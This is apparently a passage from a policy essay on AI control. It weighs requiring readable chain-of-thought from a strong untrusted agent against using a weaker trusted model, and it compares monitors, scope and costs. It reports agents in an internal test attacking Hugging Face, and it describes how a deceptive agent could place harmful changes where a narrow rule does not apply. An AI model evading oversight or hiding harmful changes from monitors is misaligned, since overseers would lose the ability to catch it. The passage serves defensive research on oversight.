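The company could also give the work to a weaker model that it trusts, without imposing the requirement on that model. Suppose the strong agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without restrictions and the trusted model completes 65. If the requirement reduces the strong agent to 60, it is pointless, because the trusted model completes more tasks and poses less risk. The company should give up at most the strong agent's lead of 15 tasks, even if the requirement made oversight perfect.

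CaMeL's policies may come close to this ceiling on some work. With the policies on, models completed 19 to 29% of Slack tasks. In a separate study without CaMeL, the weakest of five models completed 23% of a wider set of tasks. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ and that model had no protection against instructions hidden in the data. A company could easily make the same comparison on its own work before adopting a strict rule.

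The result from *Monitoring Monitorability* lowers the ceiling further. If a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, the trusted model may be better than a comparison at equal reasoning effort suggests. The strong agent is then worth constraining mainly for tasks that the trusted model can't do however long it reasons. The ceiling also changes with new releases, because the requirement is easier to justify when the untrusted model has a larger lead over the trusted one.

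The company also has to compare the constrained agent with the trusted model on each task. The agent might complete fewer tasks in total but still complete five that the trusted model never manages. The company could then use the agent for those five and the trusted model for everything else.

### How widely to apply it

The best argument for a broad requirement is that a developer can't afford to pay for legibility if its competitors don't. If only one company's model becomes 10% more expensive, its customers may leave, but if every company's does, none gains an advantage. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues on grounds of accountability that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

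Rosario (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that in November Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. They would restrict how capable models become rather than directly require legible outputs. They could still preserve models' reliance on written reasoning, because models with lower perplexity can do more without it. Pachocki didn't suggest a first limit or a starting date.

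A broad requirement also covers work that nobody expected to be dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal test, and investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct what happened. If readable reasoning had been required only for customers' high-stakes work, the investigators might have had much less evidence.

But for now, a rule against opaque architectures would depend largely on companies' own word that they comply, because a model's architecture is among the things companies most want to keep secret. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI announced outside assessors in November. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of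 them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and one group must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships.

Supporters of a narrower requirement can point to the break-even calculation, since a strict rule may be worth its cost for code that reads account details but not for code that lays out an invoice. Leike makes a similar point about using AI for alignment research, where the model isn't competing for customers. If the research costs 1% as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax raises its cost to only 11% of that system's. Leike thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable. An untrusted model could do unusual damage in such research, because the safety of its successors may depend on the results.

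A narrow requirement fails if the company misjudges which outputs are high-stakes. Moving temporary files to a shared folder, for example, looks routine. A deceptive agent that knows the rule would put harmful changes where it doesn't apply. The company can make this harder by classifying each change by what the program can access rather than by the agent's stated purpose. Any change to code that handles account details, even in a temporary copy, would then need the stricter form.

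The money could instead go to better overseers, which would not restrict how the strong model works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all customer use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power, and that it needs techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. These could include monitors that examine a model's internal activity, and training a model to report its own misconduct separately. If such techniques work, a legibility requirement will add less. For example, if a better monitor catches 85% of harmful high-stakes changes without the requirement and 90% with it, the gain in detection, d, falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The expected harm avoided then falls from £1,000 to £250, barely more than the £240 cost.

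These techniques are not ready to replace readable reasoning. In September Korbak wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. A developer that gives up readable reasoning too early may also find the decision hard to reverse. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Alex Mallen, who expects that companies would face a huge cost in switching back to models that think in natural language. Relaxing the requirement once better overseers exist would be much easier, so an unsure developer should keep the less burdensome protections for written reasoning until then.
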